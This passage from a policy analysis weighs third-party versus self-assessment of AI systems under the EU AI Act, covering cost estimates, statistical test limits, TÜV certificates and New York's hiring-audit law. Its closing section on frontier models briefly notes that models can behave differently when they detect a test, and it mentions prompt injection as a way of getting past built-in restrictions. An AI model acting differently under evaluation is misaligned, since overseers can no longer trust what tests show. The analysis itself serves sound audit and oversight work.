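The burden of such a sum depends on how many units the manufacturer sells. A cost of 40,400 euros adds 404 euros per machine in a series of 100, but about 0.40 euros per device in a series of 100,000. ZVEI is therefore right that fixed costs weigh more on industrial AI, which usually sells in smaller numbers than consumer products. An extra 404 euros is manageable for a special machine that costs half a million euros, but too much for a cheap sensor.

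The larger estimate comes from the study behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European machine tool association CECIMO, describes the 319,000 euros as the initial compliance cost for a small or medium-sized firm, followed by up to 150,000 euros a year. Most of this is probably the cost of a new quality management system. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that worked on the study, estimated that such a system costs 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 euros a year for maintenance, and stressed that only firms without one pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to count this cost at all, because most companies that make AI already have such a system. Many manufacturers of machines and medical devices also have one.

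ZVEI does not separate the tester's fee from the other costs in the smaller estimate, although it says the Commission took the testing industry's input into account. The 2021 study estimated a similar amount, about 30,000 euros a year for an average AI product, according to DataGuidance's summary. The listed costs cover training data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but do not include a tester's fee.

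| Estimate | What it covers | Tester's fee |
|---|---|---|
| 23,850–40,400 euros per product (ZVEI) | Extra compliance costs if existing management tools can be used | Share unknown |
| Up to 319,000 euros (CECIMO) | Initial compliance costs of a smaller firm | Share unknown |
| 193,000–330,000 euros (CEPS) | A new quality management system | Not included |
| About 30,000 euros a year (DataGuidance) | Meeting the Act's requirements for one product | Not listed |
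| 600,000 euros (CECIMO) | Initial costs including certification and staff | Included, share unclear |

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 draft, the Commission did estimate the cost of verification separately, at 3,000 to 7,500 euros for a supplier, on top of 6,000 to 7,000 euros for meeting the requirements. Even the upper figure for verification adds only 75 euros per machine in a series of 100. These estimates are old and probably too low, but based on them, the test may cost less than meeting the requirements.

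Industry sources give much higher costs. The notes to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cite a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which lists more than 200,000 euros for certification and 100,000 euros for staff. Added to the roughly 320,000 euros from the 2021 study, this would explain the 600,000 euros. If certification costs that much, small firms have a serious complaint. However, the certification figure comes from an association of AI companies and is nearly thirty times the Commission's highest estimate for verification.

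Industry has also cited the total cost as if the reform would save all of it. DIGITALEUROPE announced in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the machinery deal would spare a typical smaller firm up to 600,000 euros of duplicate costs in the first year. A month earlier, it had assured critics that all high-risk obligations would remain and only the procedure would change. If so, firms would still bear most of the cost.

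DIGITALEUROPE puts the burden of applying the AI Act and product law side by side at 31 billion euros over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave the same figure in 2021 for the cost of the whole draft Act to the economy. Because the two estimates cover different things, they are unlikely to both be right.

The relevant cost in deciding who should assess an AI system is the notified body's fee plus the cost of any delay, minus what a careful self-assessment would have cost. None of the associations has published that figure. Total compliance costs can't be used instead, because they include documenting data, keeping logs and arranging human oversight, which a provider has to do in either case.

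### Are certified products safer?

Outside tests could be worth even a high price if they prevented enough harm. ZVEI and DIGITALEUROPE are right that more testing does not automatically make products safer, but they give no failure rates for products that manufacturers assessed themselves. The TÜV AI.Lab's analysis gives none for certified products either, so both sides argued about the omnibus without the most useful evidence.

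Some evidence exists for ordinary consumer goods. Testing companies' trade associations have bought electrical products in shops, tested them and reported many more dangerous faults in self-declared products than in certified ones. A difference in that direction is plausible, but the associations ran the tests themselves, and their members sell certification. Even independent tests might not show that certification made the products safer. Where certification is voluntary, careful manufacturers are more likely to buy it, so their products might have been safer anyway.

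It is also unclear how far such results apply to AI. A tester can find out whether a charger overheats by plugging it in, and other chargers from the same production line will behave much the same. But software that ranks job applicants may work well on the test data and badly on a particular employer's applicants.

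## Can an outside auditor test a machine-learning system?

An outside auditor can check how a provider develops and documents an AI system, and can measure how often the system makes mistakes in a clearly defined use. Nobody can yet test everything that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, might do. Most of the technical limits also affect providers that assess themselves, so they are a weaker argument against third-party assessment than they seem. But limited access and frequent updates are mainly problems for outsiders.

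### Why a learned model is harder to test than a lift

TÜV companies have long experience testing physical products. Jürgens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, describes how they throw hailstones at solar panels and drive over electric cars' charging cables. Such tests work because engineers know what the product should do, and because one result covers many untested cases (a lift cable that holds two tonnes will also hold one).

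A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, so its developers don't write out how to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Because no written specification covers every case, an auditor has to judge the system by its results. The provider has the same difficulty, although it knows what it was trying to build.

The result on one input is also a poor guide to the result on another. A system may recognise a road sign in two photographs and misread it in a third that differs only by a little glare. Testing every input is impossible, since even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A provider can run more tests than a visiting auditor, but it can't test every input either.

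A system or the conditions it works in can change after the test. Software that reads X-rays may do worse once the hospital buys a different scanner. The provider may also retrain the model a month after receiving the certificate. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as one. Self-assessment has an advantage here, because a notified body returns only for periodic audits.

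### How many test cases are enough?

Nobody can test every input, so the practical alternative is to test a random sample. The Austrian testing firm TÜV Austria demanded this in its November 2023 position paper, *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*. The firm rejects reviews of risky AI based only on documents. It calls for a precise definition of the intended use, minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and statistical tests on independent random samples.

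If a system gets a share p of all cases wrong, the chance that it gets all n independent test cases right is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. An auditor who sees no errors in n cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, its error rate is below 0.1%. That may be good enough for sorting post, but a system that checks a million travellers a year could still make up to 1,000 mistakes. To show a rate below one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million cases without an error. A single error among the 3,000 raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The limit is also higher for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases concern people over 70, and the system gets all 60 right, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate for them is below 5%.

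The limit holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble actual use. A test on 3,000 daylight photographs doesn't show how well a system works for night driving, and 3,000 pictures of the same 30 people are not independent. Somebody must also know the right answer to each case. A biopsy can settle whether a scan shows a tumour, but nobody finds out whether a rejected job applicant would have been good at the job.

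The arithmetic is the same for a provider, which can often collect test cases more cheaply from its own customers. But a provider may have trained the model on some of the test cases, or changed the model until it passed that test. An outside auditor can detect both problems by using cases the provider hasn't seen.

TÜV Austria is too optimistic about its own test procedure, TRUSTED AI, which it developed with the University of Linz and a software research centre. The paper states that the procedure already covers all the necessary elements and guarantees that a system meets them. But no sample can guarantee that conditions will stay the same, and the paper concedes that most models provide no well-founded measure of their own uncertainty. The paper says that even audits of complex systems have remained affordable, but gives no figures. TÜV Austria also has a product to sell. Its *Vertrauenswürdige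 KI* (2026) advertises independent AI certification by its joint venture TRUSTIFAI.

### What the new TÜV certificates cover

The German TÜV companies plan to start their joint certification programme in 2027. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband still expected to offer it by the end of that year (*TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*). The TÜV AI.Lab developed three certificates, which customers can choose separately. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) gives the clearest account of them.

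| Certificate | What it covers | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements for AI outside the high-risk class | Probably mostly processes and documents |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a specific use and how the provider limits them | Documents and on-site checks |
| AI Assurance | Also selected properties of the system, such as robustness against unexpected inputs | Documents, on-site checks and tests of the system |

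Only the AI Assurance certificate clearly includes performance measurement. A company with an AI Risk Coverage certificate has shown that it manages its risks, but the auditor may never have measured how often its software is wrong. The programme assesses AI in a specific use, so none of its certificates covers the overall behaviour of a general-purpose model. The certificates are also voluntary and do not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

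Checking a provider's processes is still useful. Under the published requirements for TÜV Saarland's seal, for example, a provider must monitor its system in operation, keep structured logs, and define how it tests the system and handles deviations. A firm without such procedures will probably overlook faults, though following them all doesn't guarantee a good model.

The programme's pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). The TÜV-Verband calls the pilot phase a success, but it does not appear to have published how many faults the auditors found or what the tests cost. Those figures would have been valuable evidence for its case. According to Hesse, the experience from the pilots will be used to set the final test criteria.

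### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) found that the difference between reading documents and testing a system matters in practice. They assessed facial emotion recognition software from an art installation in which a webcam records the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the detected emotion. The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt it so that they could correct its faults.

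The researchers used an assessment catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness, partly because they lacked time.

The rebuilt model had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right in 53.88% of cases. The documented accuracy looked acceptable, but tests showed that the model assigned a probability of only about 27% to its answers, compared with 25% if all four emotions were equally likely. The training images also came without information on age, gender or ethnicity, so nobody could check whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

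The researchers added images and demographic labels, built a larger model and repeated the assessment. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the required minimum of 60%, but the earlier figure came from a different set of images, so the two are not strictly comparable. The model's confidence rose to 78.7%. If that is the average over all answers, it is now too high for a model that is right 68% of the time.

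For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%. The researchers could not find more training images for this group and left the gap because elderly people were not the installation's main audience. The system still passed on both dimensions. This is defensible for an art installation, but would not be for a device that monitors patients in a care home. The result depends heavily on who defines the use and sets the minimum, and a provider with a product to sell has a reason to choose both in its own favour.

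Autischer and colleagues stress that passing did not mean conformity with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the Act's assessment procedure, which covers much more than reliability and fairness. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, a provider of emotion recognition would still need a notified body.

The study is small and covers a single system, but it supports TÜV Austria's objection to paper-based reviews. It also supports the manufacturers to some extent, because people working on the system found and corrected its faults themselves, although they were researchers with no launch date to meet.

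### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor with query access can send inputs to a system and read the outputs. With suitable test cases, the auditor can measure the error rate in a defined use, but often can't explain the errors from query access alone. If the emotion recognition software had returned only the name of an emotion, an outsider could not have seen how low its confidence was.

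Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. With the model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause an error, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Training data and documentation help them find groups missing from the data, or test cases the model has already seen.

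Under the AI Act, notified bodies get access to the trained model only as a last resort, so they cannot start with methods that need its weights. The TÜV-Verband's 2023 request for broader access was therefore reasonable on technical grounds. Broader access also increases the risk of leaks, but providers can reduce that risk by having auditors work on the providers' own computers.

A provider that assesses itself normally has none of these problems, which is one of the best technical arguments for self-assessment. The argument is weaker for firms that build on another company's model. A small company whose hiring software sends job applications to a large AI developer's model may have only query access to that model, even though it is the most important part of the product.

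Legislators can also leave open how auditors get access to a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules for auditing hiring software largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision.

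### New York's compulsory audits

Providers in the EU may assess their own hiring software. New York City, by contrast, has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, which bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US authorities have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

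Few employers published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the first six months. According to a 2024 study cited in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), 5% of 391 employers had posted one, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. The low share does not show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The good ratios are also hard to interpret, since employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them.

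The audits also measure little. A later study examined the 116 that were publicly available and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". *Applied and Filtered* illustrates the problem with data from Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 93% of the men's. An audit of overall hiring would have found nothing wrong. But when the researchers examined each stage separately, they found that women were less likely than men to reach the shortlist for full-time jobs (a ratio of 0.758) and for jobs with mid-range salaries (0.786).

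Even a simple ratio requires good data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups among the practical difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for an auditing firm and have developed software for these audits, so they have an interest in the market, but no obvious interest in exposing weaknesses in the data it uses.

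The latest official review of how the city enforces the law, by the New York State Comptroller, dates from December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

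Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency also did not review the published audits properly. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to enforce its rules more aggressively in general, with more money and staff.

New York's experience is a warning for the TÜV-Verband, because a duty to hire an independent auditor achieved little there with a narrow test and a passive authority. It does not show that self-assessment would have worked better, since self-assessment depends even more on public authorities to find violations, and New York's authority missed them. The city's audits look only for bias, so they are also much narrower than a third-party assessment under the AI Act.

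### Frontier models

A frontier model has no single intended use, so an auditor cannot draw a random sample of everything that people might ask it, and the 3/n rule gives no limit for its overall error rate. Testers instead look for particular dangers, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule one out, because a better question might still bring it out. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, and this affects developers' own tests as much as outside ones.

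TÜV NORD has acknowledged some of these limits in its plans for testing language models. heise online reports that no single test method covers all the risks, and that nobody has a method to prevent prompt injections, which are instructions that get a model to bypass its built-in restrictions. A tester can still grade how well a model resists them and rule out certain uses. This approach is sensible for a bank's chatbot, where the bank controls its use, but less useful for a model that anyone can use for any purpose.

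In their 2026 white paper on frontier models, the TÜV-Verband and the TÜV AI.Lab demand independent tests and a binding international safety framework. They also call for building up testing expertise, which suggests there is not yet enough. No TÜV company appears to have published a test of a frontier model. The companies' experience with medical devices and industrial plants should help them judge a model's use in those fields, but it is little evidence that they could determine whether a model would help someone design a virus.

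Developers have the weights, the training data and much more computing power, so a TÜV company that can only send questions to the system would probably find less than the developer's own staff. It could still expose a developer that plays down its staff's findings, but only if it also had the internal test results.
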